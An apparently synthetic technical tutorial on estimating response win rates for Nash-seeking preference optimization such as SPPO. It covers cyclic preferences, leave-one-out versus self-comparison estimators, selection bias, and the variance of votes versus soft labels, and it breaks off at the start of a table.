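# Estimating Win Rates from Sampled Responses in Nash-Seeking Preference Optimization

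## The win rate of a response and its role in Nash-seeking training

Given a text called the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy, written π. After first training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on preferences. People, or a second model in their place, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they like better, and training shifts the policy toward the sort of response they pick.

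Most preference optimization methods turn pairwise comparisons into a score for each response and train the policy to score highly. A smaller family of methods skips the score and treats each comparison as a contest. These methods look for a policy whose responses no other policy beats on average, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium. Each step toward it requires the win rate of a given response, which is how often it would beat a fresh response from the current policy. Nobody can compute the win rate exactly for a language model.

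### Pairwise probabilities and win rates

For a fixed prompt, the pairwise probability h(y, y') is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this quantity. Anyone who does not prefer y prefers y', so h(y, y') + h(y', y) = 1. A response ties with itself, so h(y, y) = 1/2.

A preference model is a neural network that takes the prompt and both responses and returns an estimate of h. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses one called PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. The language models whose responses it compares in the experiments have 7 and 8 billion.

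Now fix the policy at round t of training, π_t. The win rate of a response is its average pairwise probability over opponents, meaning responses that come from π_t:

p(y) = Σ π_t(y') · h(y, y'), with the sum over all responses y'.

Suppose the policy can give only three responses to some prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

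| Response | Probability under π_t | h against A | h against B | h against C | Win rate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.517 |
| B | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.450 |
| C | 0.2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.533 |

For C the sum is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.533. C has the highest win rate even though the policy samples it least often, because it does well against A, which the policy samples half the time. If the probabilities of A, B and C shift to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, C's win rate drops to 0.45, although the preferences have not changed. A win rate therefore depends on both the response and the policy, and it is out of date after every policy update.

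### Why one score per response is not enough

The usual way to score responses is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a number r(y) and sets h(y, y') = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y')). This is a strong assumption. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then under this model A must beat C with probability about 0.778, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*.

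No scoring scheme, Bradley-Terry or otherwise, can represent the preferences in the table. A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, and no three numbers satisfy this. Such a loop is called a Condorcet cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that, of any two responses, the one the majority prefers gets the higher score. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

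Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one third of the population ranks the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. The majorities then match the table exactly. Munos and colleagues build the same case from three people who each grade the responses on their own scale.

It is harder to say how common cycles are in practice. Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle in about 6% of them. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, provided that at least three labelers each draw a ranking at random from a model in which no response is overwhelmingly favored. Both results concern hypothetical labelers. Even when a long list of candidates contains a cycle, it may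 involve only responses that the policy rarely gives, where it does little harm.

There is some evidence from machine judges too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) covers cycles that appear when a language model makes the same forced choices repeatedly. Its explanation resembles the population one, in that the model's choices may mix several coherent orderings. PairRM can represent cycles because it takes both responses as input together and nothing forces its outputs to add up the way differences between scores would. Outputs that don't add up need not form a cycle, so this shows only that PairRM has the capacity. However, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that ranking K candidates with a pairwise model takes a number of comparisons that grows with K², whereas a scoring model needs one pass per candidate.

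### The preference game and its equilibrium

Without scores there may be no best response, so the aim of training needs restating. Munos and colleagues restate it as a game. One player picks a policy π, the other picks π', each draws a response, and the first player's payoff is the average probability that the response from π wins. The second player gets one minus that. The goal is the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

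π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π'),

where P(π ≻ π') is the average of h(y, y') with y from π and y' from π'. The payoffs always sum to 1, and von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that two players who both use π* are in a Nash equilibrium: neither gains by switching.

A player can always get 1/2 by copying the opponent's policy, so the value of the game is 1/2. A policy is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no response has a win rate above 1/2 against it. The policy in the table is not an equilibrium, since C has a win rate of 0.533 against it. The policy that gives A, B and C probability one third each is an equilibrium, because each response then has a win rate of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2.

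The equilibrium can be a single response even when some responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium is to give the fourth response every time. They show that, again without exact ties, the equilibrium consists of a single response if and only if some response beats each of the others by majority, and that this equilibrium is then the only one. When the three responses in a cycle are the only ones available, as in the table, the equilibrium must put some probability on each.

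Munos and colleagues see an advantage in a mixed equilibrium. In their example, the preferences of three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle among three responses. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, one response has the highest Bradley-Terry score, and a policy that maximizes the score always gives that response. If the first group is slightly larger, a different response has the highest score. The equilibrium changes smoothly instead. When the first group makes up 30.3% of the population and the others 34.8% each, the equilibrium gives the three responses with probabilities of 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. The argument is more convincing for prompts that ask for opinions, since a mixture may not be what anyone wants from a factual question.

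### The multiplicative-weights update

To find the equilibrium, Wu and colleagues start from an algorithm for repeated games that Freund and Schapire published in 1999. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that grows with its win rate:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η p(y)).

The step size η sets how far one round moves the policy, and it also scales any error in p. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication one divides by the total, Z = Σ π_t(y) exp(η p(y)), to make the probabilities sum to 1. With η = 1, the policy in the table goes from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.508, 0.285 and 0.207, so B's probability falls and the other two rise.

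Taking logarithms gives the form that training uses:

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η p(y) − log Z.

The left side is the log-ratio of new to old probability. On the right, only the first term depends on the response.

For this update, Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all T rounds approaches the equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√T when η shrinks at the same rate. The proof assumes that each round carries out the update exactly. It does not cover the last policy, which is the one a developer would want to deploy. In the running example, C gains while A is common, then B gains because it beats C, and the policy can keep circling the equal mixture.

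Other work deals with the circling. Munos and colleagues penalize distance from a reference policy and let responses compete against a blend of the current policy and that reference. They prove that the last policy then converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, which differs slightly from the original. To avoid the resulting bias, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* shows that this brings the last policy to the original equilibrium, as long as some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the basic update to games with more than two players, with the same 1/√T guarantee for the average policy. The variants use different opponents and combine the update steps differently, but all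 of them require a response's win rate against a distribution of opponents.

### The SPPO loss

A language model has no table of responses in which to overwrite the probabilities one by one. Its parameters determine all of them at once, so training can only push the parameters until the log-ratios come close to the right values. Wu and colleagues do this with a square loss. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization or SPPO, looks for the policy π that minimizes the average, over prompts and over responses y from π_t, of

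( log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η (p(y) − 1/2) )².

The 1/2 appears because the method replaces log Z, the log of the normalizer, with the constant η/2. Wu and colleagues derive this value for the case in which every comparison is a fair coin toss.

The quantity η(p(y) − 1/2) is the regression target, and p(y) − 1/2 is the margin. A response with a win rate of 1/2 has a target of zero and keeps its probability. In the example with η = 1, the targets are +0.017 for A, −0.050 for B and +0.033 for C, while the exact log-ratios are +0.016, −0.051 and +0.033.

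Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes the normalizer, since log Z is the same in both, and several related methods do this. Wu and colleagues object that a loss on the difference fixes only the gap between the better and the worse response, so training can satisfy it by making the worse one less likely without making the better one more likely. Both approaches use win rates to set the training target. Wu and colleagues also show that the SPPO loss is close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the win rate as the reward, so an error in p(y) acts as an error in the reward.

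### Why the win rate has to be estimated

The sum that defines p(y) includes every response the policy could give. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10^448 possible responses of 100 tokens alone. Each term would require a call to the preference model, and the weights in the sum change with every policy update. Computing each h from two Bradley-Terry scores would not help, because p(y) would still be an average over all opponents.

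Training therefore samples a few opponents from the policy and averages the comparison results. How to average them is a separate question. This sampling introduces three kinds of error, which can all be shown with response C from the table, whose true win rate is 0.533.

The first comes from having few opponents. Against a single opponent, C scores 2/3 if the opponent is A, 1/3 if it is B, and 1/2 if it is also C. These scores average to the correct win rate of 0.533 over many draws, but no single draw gives that value. About one draw in three produces B, and training on that draw makes C less likely.

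Second, the comparison may return a vote of 0 or 1 where the estimate needs a probability. Wu and colleagues reasonably define h as the average of such votes, but one annotator comparing C with A gives only a single vote. One vote on C against one random opponent is 1 in 53.3% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the estimated margin is always plus or minus one half, although the true margin is 0.033.

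The third error comes from a faulty preference model. Suppose the model estimates h(C, A) as 0.55 when the true value is 2/3. The win rate it implies for C is then 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.475. The margin over 1/2 has changed from positive to negative, so the update lowers the probability of a response it should raise. More opponents reduce the first error and more votes reduce the second, but here they only bring the estimate closer to 0.475.

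## Turning sampled responses into a win-rate estimate

Published methods for estimating a win rate differ in where the opponents come from and in whether a response counts among its own opponents. Both choices matter even when the preference model makes no mistakes, so suppose for now that it returns the true h.

### Fresh opponents

Take a response y as given. The simplest estimator draws m new responses y'_1, ..., y'_m from the current policy π_t and uses them only as opponents:

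p̂(y) = ( h(y, y'_1) + ... + h(y, y'_m) ) / m.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p(y), the quantity it estimates. Each opponent y'_j is drawn from π_t independently of y, so the expected value of h(y, y'_j) is p(y) by definition. An average of m such terms has the same expected value for any m, including m = 1. Using more opponents makes the estimate less noisy but does not change its expected value.

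Wu and colleagues first write the finite-sample SPPO loss with this estimator, drawing y from π_t and comparing it with K further responses from π_t. The same idea appears in work on best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and a scoring model picks the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a fresh response scores below a given one by comparing the given response with a pool of separately drawn responses. This frequency is the given response's win rate if the higher score always wins. The estimator is unbiased for every finite pool, so enlarging the pool only reduces noise.

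The drawback is that the language model generates m responses and training never learns from them.

### Leave-one-out

The alternative is to let every response do both jobs. Draw K responses y_1, ..., y_K from π_t, compare every pair, and score each response by its average result against the others:

p̂_i = (1/(K−1)) · Σ h(y_i, y_j), with the sum over all j other than i.

This is the leave-one-out estimate. It is unbiased because, for a fixed response y_i = y, the other K−1 responses come from π_t independently of y, so the earlier proof applies with m = K−1. The same holds for each of the K responses.

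"Leave one out" means excluding a single draw, not every draw with the same text. If the policy gives the same response twice, the two copies count as opponents and tie. Removing duplicates before averaging would bias the estimate, because the true win rate also includes a tie whenever the policy repeats y.

In the earlier example with the cycle of A, B and C, suppose five draws produce A three times and B and C once each.

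| Response | True win rate | Leave-one-out estimate | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.433 |
| C | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.567 |

For C, the leave-one-out estimate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.583. This is too high because A makes up three quarters of C's opponents in this sample but only half of the policy's responses. Some other samples would give an estimate that is too low. The last column shows the estimates when each response also counts among its own opponents.

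### The self-comparison

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues run uses the average over all K responses:

p̃_i = (1/K) · Σ h(y_i, y_j), with the sum over all j from 1 to K.

This looks like the fresh-opponent formula with m = K, and it would be that if y_i were a separate draw. In the algorithm, however, y_i is one of the K responses, so one of the K comparisons sets it against itself and returns 1/2. The other K−1 comparisons are the ones in the leave-one-out estimate, which gives

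p̃_i = ( 1/2 + (K−1) · p̂_i ) / K.

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides leaves

p̃_i − 1/2 = ((K−1)/K) · (p̂_i − 1/2).

The self-comparison therefore multiplies the estimated margin by (K−1)/K in every sample. Since p̂_i is unbiased, the expected margin is (K−1)/K times the true one. The factor is 0.5 at K = 2 and 0.8 at K = 5. In the table, C's margin falls from 0.083 to 0.067. The self-comparison also limits estimates to between 0.25 and 0.75 at K = 2, and between 0.1 and 0.9 at K = 5.

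The true win rate includes a tie between y and itself, but this does not justify the self-comparison, because the tie's weight in the true win rate is only π_t(y). For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, that weight is about 10^−30, whereas the self-comparison at K = 5 gives the tie a weight of one fifth. When the policy often repeats itself, the leave-one-out average already counts the duplicates at the right rate.

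In training, the shrinkage acts as a smaller step size. The regression target is η times the margin, so using p̃ with step size η gives the same targets as using p̂ with step size η(K−1)/K. Wu and colleagues set η to 1000, so the effective step size is 800 at K = 5 and 500 at K = 2. An exact multiplicative-weights update would also have the smaller step size, because the constant 1/(2K) that the self-comparison adds to every estimate cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

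When K is fixed, tuning η can correct any harm this does. Comparing different values of K at the same η, as Wu and colleagues do for K = 2 and K = 5, is a problem because it changes the step size along with the number of opponents.

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this formula, which divides by K and includes the self-comparison, but describes the estimate as the average win rate against "all other sampled responses", which would be leave-one-out. At K = 5, reimplementing the method from the description instead of the formula makes the training targets 1.25 times as large. S-SPPO then shrinks the margin again by multiplying it by 1 − S, where S measures how similar in meaning the best and worst of the five responses are. If S is 0.5, the margin that enters the loss is 0.4 times the leave-one-out margin. Because S varies from prompt to prompt, no single change to η can undo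 this second shrinkage.

### Estimates that always average one half

When every pair is compared, the K estimates for a prompt always average one half. Each pair adds h(y_i, y_j) to one response's total and h(y_j, y_i) to the other's, which sum to 1. There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the K totals sum to K(K−1)/2. Dividing each total by K−1 gives leave-one-out estimates that sum to K/2 and therefore average 1/2. Including self-comparisons does not change this average, since each counts as one half.

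The proof relies on h(y, y') + h(y', y) = 1. A preference model whose output depends on the order of the responses violates this identity, unless we average over both orders. With votes, the identity holds exactly if the same vote determines both h(y, y') and h(y', y), but only on average if each is estimated from separate votes.

The true win rates of the sampled responses don't have to average 0.5. In the sample of three A's, one B and one C, they average 0.507. The gap can be much larger. If all five draws are excellent, their true win rates might average 0.8, but the estimates still average 0.5, so some excellent responses get targets below zero. Leave-one-out is still unbiased, because unbiasedness refers to the average over all the groups in which a given response could appear, and a good response that lands in a strong group this time will land in weaker ones at other times.

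If all the candidates face the same pool of fresh opponents, a weak pool raises every estimate. But in leave-one-out estimation, a comparison error that raises one response's estimate lowers another's.

The constant average also matters for reinforcement-learning methods that score a response relative to its group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that such methods give a within-group win rate K/(K−1) times its intended weight relative to an ordinary reward. For RLOO, the other K−1 estimates sum to K/2 − p̂_i, so subtracting their mean from p̂_i gives (K/(K−1)) · (p̂_i − 1/2). At K = 5, this is 1.25 times the margin p̂_i − 1/2. If the estimates include the self-comparison, the factor exactly cancels the resulting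 shrinkage and restores the leave-one-out margin.

Gao and colleagues also propose Team-GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the group's total reward. That works for a reward such as diversity, which varies from group to group. With win rates, it would give every response zero credit, because the total is always K/2. A Nash-seeking update has to treat the opponents as fixed and credit each response only with its own win rate.

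For the same reason, the average within-group win rate does not measure progress, since it is one half both before and after training. A similar problem arises in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which takes its rewards from contests among sampled responses. The opponents change with every policy update, so a rising or flat reward curve does not reliably indicate convergence. The method uses the curve only to check that the reward computation works and relies on separate evaluations to judge the model.

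### A single opponent

With m = 1, the estimate is a single value of h. If K = 2 as well, each response can be the other's only opponent, which gives estimates of h and 1 − h. Wu and colleagues write a version of the SPPO loss for this case, with targets η(h − 1/2) for one response and η(1/2 − h) for the other. If a vote replaces h, the targets are +η/2 for the winner and −η/2 for the loser.

Labeling a response the winner or loser after seeing the vote does not bias its estimate, as long as training uses both responses. A response with a win rate of 0.6 wins 60% of its pairs and loses 40%, so its average target is 0.6 × η/2 − 0.4 × η/2 = 0.1η, which equals the correct value, η(0.6 − 0.5).

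In their experiment with K = 2, however, Wu and colleagues use a different formula, which includes the self-comparison:

p̃ = ( 1/2 + h(y_w, y_l) ) / 2,

where y_w and y_l are the better and worse response. A certain win gives 0.75 here and 1.0 in the pair loss. The two formulas differ by a factor of two in the target, although both apply SPPO to a single pair.

### Selection bias

The proofs so far assume that the response was not chosen based on its results. SPPO's experiments break this assumption. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues sample five responses, score each by its average PairRM output against all five, and keep the highest- and lowest-scored. They then estimate the win rates of these two from the same five responses. They keep only two for a fair comparison with earlier methods, which train on one pair per prompt.

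The leave-one-out proof assumes that the other four responses are ordinary draws from the policy, which is no longer true once we know that y came out on top. A response comes out on top partly because it is good and partly because its four opponents happened to be weak, so selection bias makes its estimated win rate too high on average.

The bias is easiest to calculate when responses have a strict order of quality, so that the better of two always wins and h is always 0 or 1. If each response also has negligible probability, ties can be ignored, and a response's win rate is the probability that the policy samples a worse one. For a response drawn from the policy, this win rate, u, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

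Five random points on the interval from 0 to 1 divide it into six gaps of equal average length, so on average the highest point lies at 5/6 and the lowest at 1/6. The formula that Schweisthal and colleagues use for best-of-N sampling also gives 5/6 for the highest point. Best-of-N returns a response of rank u about N·u^(N−1) times as often as ordinary sampling, so for N = 5 the average rank is the average of u under the weight 5u^4.

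The estimates do not depend on where the five points lie. The best response beats all four others, so its leave-one-out estimate is 1.0. Including the self-comparison gives (4 + 1/2)/5 = 0.9, and the two-response formula gives 0.75.

| | True win rate, on average | Leave-one-out | Average over all five | Two-response formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 0.833 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Worst of five | 0.167 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
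| Target for the best, η = 1000 | +333 | +500 | +400 | +250 |

Leave-one-out is unbiased for a response taken at random, but it does worst here, making the target for the best response one and a half times as large as it should be. Including the self-comparison happens to remove part of the error by moving the estimate toward one half, though the two-response formula moves it too far. Using the best and worst responses in the pair loss without a self-comparison would again give 1.0 and 0.0.

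These averages don't show what happens to responses of middling quality. A response that is better than 60% of what the policy produces is the best in 0.6^4, or 13%, of its groups and the worst in 0.4^4, or 2.6%. Training uses it only in those groups, where its leave-one-out estimate averages 0.84, or 0.77 with the self-comparison, although its true win rate is 0.6. A regression on such targets would push up slightly above-average responses almost as much as excellent ones.

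How much the self-comparison helps depends on the preferences. Suppose they are mild, with h(y, y') = 1/2 + 0.2 · (u − u'), so that even the best response beats the worst only 70% of the time. The best of five then has an average true win rate of 0.567. Leave-one-out gives 0.583, while the average over all five matches the true value exactly. This is because, with this h, the all-five estimate depends only on the difference between a response's u and the mean u of its group, and that mean is one half on average no matter which member we pick afterwards. The two-response formula also gives 0.567. Real preferences presumably lie between mild and strict, so SPPO's estimates for its selected responses are probably too extreme, but less so than leave-one-out estimates would be.

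Votes add another source of noise. Suppose all five responses are equally good, so every true win rate is 0.5, and a fair coin toss decides each of the ten pairs. Of the 1,024 possible outcomes, 320 have a response that wins all four of its comparisons, 680 have a highest win count of three, and in the other 24 every response wins twice. On average, a response with the most wins gets a leave-one-out estimate of 0.82, or 0.76 with the self-comparison. Training would make that response more likely even though it is no better than the others. SPPO avoids this problem because PairRM returns probabilities, but a method that collects one human vote per pair and keeps the winner does not.

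### Removing the bias

Drawing new opponents after the selection solves the problem. The method samples five responses, keeps the best and the worst by any rule, and only then draws m new responses from π_t to estimate the two win rates. The selection cannot depend on responses that did not yet exist, so the new opponents are ordinary draws from the policy, and the estimate for each kept response equals its true win rate on average. Under the strict order, the estimates for the best and worst now average 5/6 and 1/6. Both kept responses can face the same new opponents, which correlates the errors of the two estimates but does not bias either one.

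With m = 4, unbiased estimates require the language model to produce nine responses per prompt instead of five, and the preference model to make eight more comparisons. This adds work to the slowest step, since generation and annotation already take about 49 of the 66 minutes in one round of S-SPPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, according to Chen and colleagues. Unbiased estimates are also noisier under a strict order. With four opponents, each estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and it varies from one draw to the next, whereas the biased estimate for the best response is always 1.0.

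One way to avoid the extra generation is to divide the five responses in advance into three candidates and two opponents. One can then pick the best and worst candidates by comparing the three with each other, and estimate their win rates against the two opponents. The estimates are unbiased, but they are rough because there are only two opponents. The best of three is also weaker on average than the best of five, and has an average win rate of 0.75 under the strict order.

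The other way is to skip selection and train on all K responses, which the general form of SPPO allows. The leave-one-out estimate is then unbiased for each response without additional samples. Training has to process five responses per prompt instead of two, and the middle-ranked responses have targets near zero, so training on them mostly keeps their probabilities unchanged.

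## How many opponents are needed with sampled votes and with soft probabilities

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true win rate on any one draw. The typical error depends on the number of opponents, m, and on whether each comparison returns a soft label, which is the probability h itself, or a single vote, which is 1 with probability h and 0 otherwise. Votes and soft labels have the same average, but votes are noisier, sometimes by a little and sometimes by a factor of twenty or more.

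### Opponent noise and vote noise

Fix a response y and draw an opponent y' from π_t. Because the opponent is random, h(y, y') is a random number, written h for short. Its average over opponents, E[h], is the win rate p, and its variance is Var(h) = E[h²] − p². Averaging m independent draws divides the variance by m, so an estimate from m soft labels has variance

Var(h) / m.

With votes, chance enters twice, once in the draw of the opponent and once in the vote. Taking both together, a vote equals 1 with probability p. Anything that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so an estimate from m votes, each on a different opponent, has variance

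p(1 − p) / m.

Adding and subtracting E[h²] shows how the two formulas are related:

p(1 − p) = E[h] − p² = (E[h²] − p²) + (E[h] − E[h²]) = Var(h) + E[h(1 − h)].

Var(h) is the opponent noise, which arises because y does better against some opponents than others. E[h(1 − h)] is the vote noise, the variance of a vote against a known opponent, averaged over opponents. Soft labels remove the vote noise and leave the opponent noise. Vote noise can't be negative, so votes are always at least as noisy as soft labels, and the two are equally noisy only if every h is 0 or 1.

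The same split appears in benchmark statistics, where questions take the place of opponents and a model's sampled answers take the place of votes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to sampling the answers. When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct token, which removes the sampling variance. If the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the total variance by two thirds. For win rates, if h is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the opponents, the opponent noise is 1/12 and the vote noise is 1/6, so removing the vote noise gives the same reduction.

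Rounding each h to 0 or 1 would also remove the vote noise, but it generally changes the win rate being estimated.

### When soft labels save comparisons

The standard error is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of the error. A standard error of 0.05 requires a variance of 0.0025. The table shows how many opponents are needed to reach that standard error for three responses, each of which faces two kinds of opponent equally often.

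| h against the two kinds | Win rate p | Opponent noise | Vote noise | Opponents with soft labels | Opponents with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0100 | 0.2000 | 4 | 84 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0900 | 0.1600 | 36 | 100 |
| 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.2304 | 0.0196 | 93 | 100 |

In the first row, the response is moderately better than every opponent. A single soft label is off by only 0.1, while a single vote is off by 0.3 or 0.7. In the last row, the response nearly always beats half of its opponents and nearly always loses to the other half. A vote is then almost as informative as a soft label, and the only way to reduce the error is to sample more opponents.

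In the extreme case, comparisons have no vote noise. In the best-of-N setting of Schweisthal and colleagues, the higher score always wins, so the estimated rank of a response has variance p(1 − p)/m, and soft labels cannot reduce it.

No row is obviously the closest to real preference data. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) offers some evidence, using a large language model, PaLM 2-L, to put probabilities on pairs of responses. The distribution of labels peaks between 0.7 and 0.9, partly because the researchers built closely matched pairs to get labels of modest confidence.

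Such labels fit the first and second rows equally well, because each one gives the probability that the better response of a pair wins and is therefore at least 0.5 by construction. If every label is 0.8 and a response is the better one in half its pairs, its h is 0.8 against half its opponents and 0.2 against the rest. It then needs 36 opponents, while the response in the first row needs 4. How much soft labels help depends on how h varies over the opponents of one response, which a histogram over all pairs does not show.

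### New opponents or repeated votes

Suppose that r people vote on each opponent. Their votes average out the vote noise but leave the opponent noise as it was, so the variance becomes

( Var(h) + E[h(1 − h)] / r ) / m.

With B votes in total and r votes per opponent, there are m = B/r opponents, and the variance is ( r · Var(h) + E[h(1 − h)] ) / B. This grows with r unless the opponent noise Var(h) is zero. So one vote per opponent is best if a vote on a new opponent takes the same compute as another vote on an old one.

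Repeating votes on the same opponents increases the standard error by an amount that depends on the opponent noise. With 84 votes and h at 0.6 or 0.8, the standard error is 0.050 with one vote on each of 84 opponents and 0.053 with four votes on each of 21 opponents. With h at 0.02 or 0.98, the same change raises the standard error from 0.055 to 0.106, because the three extra votes on each opponent nearly always repeat the first.

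*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* allows a soft label to be either a model's direct estimate or an average of several sampled votes. An average of five votes still has a fifth of the noise variance of a single vote. In the first row of the table, a standard error of 0.05 would take 20 opponents with five-vote labels, or 100 votes, compared with 84 single votes.

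In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study a similar choice in benchmarks, where the aim is to find the more accurate of two classifiers with a fixed budget of noisy labels. They prove that it is better to label more examples once each than to collect several labels per example and take the majority, as is common practice.

The opposite can hold when the labels train a classifier. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled label noise to a standard set of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabeling old examples became more valuable than labeling new ones, because too many wrong labels made the classifier worse. Noise harms an average less, because wrong votes in both directions cancel at a known rate. The argument for new opponents therefore applies to estimating a win rate, but may not apply to training a preference model.

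The argument also changes if generating new opponents takes a lot of compute. If generating one takes c times as much compute as a vote, the most compute-efficient number of votes per opponent, r, is about √(c × vote noise / opponent noise). With h at 0.6 or 0.8 and c = 1, this gives 4 or 5 votes per opponent. With h at 0.02 or 0.98, one vote per opponent is still best.

All of these formulas assume that the votes are independent, which they are not if one annotator compares y with all its opponents. In the cycle of A, B and C, for example, response C has a true win rate of 0.533 across the three groups of people. An annotator who ranks the responses A, B, C would put it at 0.1, one who ranks them B, C, A at 0.6 and one who ranks them C, A, B at 0.9, however many opponents each of them judges. The standard error of one annotator's estimate therefore never falls below 0.33, so even an unlimited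 number of votes from one person gives a less precise estimate than three votes from different people.

Benchmarks with related questions have the same problem. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error is about three times as large as the one calculated by assuming the questions are independent. For win rates, the solution is to give each comparison to a different annotator.

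### Worst-case counts

The counts so far require knowing how h varies, which nobody does before sampling. Hoeffding's inequality does without this knowledge. If m independent results all lie between 0 and 1, then

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives m = ln(40) / (2ε²). An error within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 opponents, and an error within 0.05 requires 738. The counts are the same for votes and soft labels, since both lie between 0 and 1.

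Hoeffding's counts are also pessimistic. Votes are noisiest at p = 1/2, and even there the normal approximation gives 97 and 385 opponents. Soft labels may need far fewer. Hoeffding's count shrinks with the square of the range of the results, so if h were known to lie between 0.6 and 0.8, 30 opponents would guarantee an error within 0.05. A trainer could use this only with a reliable range for h, which a few sampled values do not provide. Dorner and Hardt also improve on Hoeffding's counts for their problem of comparing two classifiers.

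More opponents are needed if the estimates for several responses must all be accurate. Splitting the 5% chance of failure among five responses raises the number of opponents per response from 185 to 265. The responses may share opponents, because adding up the chances of failure gives a valid bound even when the errors are not independent.

### Standard errors for small groups

Published training methods sample far fewer opponents than this. Munos and colleagues use one opponent per response, with either a preference model's probability or, if people can vote immediately, a single vote. They show that the expected gradient is the same either way. Wu and colleagues use groups of K = 2 and K = 5 for SPPO. The table gives the standard error of a leave-one-out estimate, which has K − 1 opponents, for groups of up to K = 16.

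| K | Opponents | Soft, h = 0.6 or 0.8 | Votes, h = 0.6 or 0.8 | Soft, h = 0.02 or 0.98 | Votes, h = 0.02 or 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.458 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.058 | 0.265 | 0.277 | 0.289 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.038 | 0.173 | 0.181 | 0.189 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.026 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.129 |

Going from K = 2 to K = 16 cuts the standard error by a factor of 3.9. Switching from votes to soft labels reduces it by a larger factor when h is 0.6 or 0.8, but has almost no effect when h is 0.02 or 0.98. Counting a response among its own opponents shrinks the margin and the standard error by the same factor, so it does not make the estimate more informative.

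Whether a standard error is small enough depends on the size of the margin being estimated. In the running example, C's true margin is 0.033. With four opponents and soft labels, the standard error is 0.073, more than twice the margin, so the estimate often has the wrong sign. Reducing the standard error to half the margin would take 76 opponents with soft labels or 896 with votes.

Evaluations of finished policies use samples of that size. Munos and colleagues use 1,000 comparisons for each pair of policies and report a 95% confidence interval of at most ±0.032. That interval is for the average result over many prompts, whereas a training target depends on the win rate of one response to one prompt.

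### Ranking two responses with close win rates

Suppose that responses a and b have win rates that differ by Δ, and that each faces its own m opponents. The difference between the two estimates has variance (σ_a² + σ_b²)/m, where σ² is Var(h) for soft labels and p(1 − p) for votes. By the normal approximation, the estimates come out in the right order 95% of the time once Δ equals 1.645 standard errors, so

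m ≈ 2.71 · (σ_a² + σ_b²) / Δ².

| Gap Δ | Soft labels, opponent noise 0.01 | Soft labels, opponent noise 0.2304 | Votes, win rates near 0.5 |
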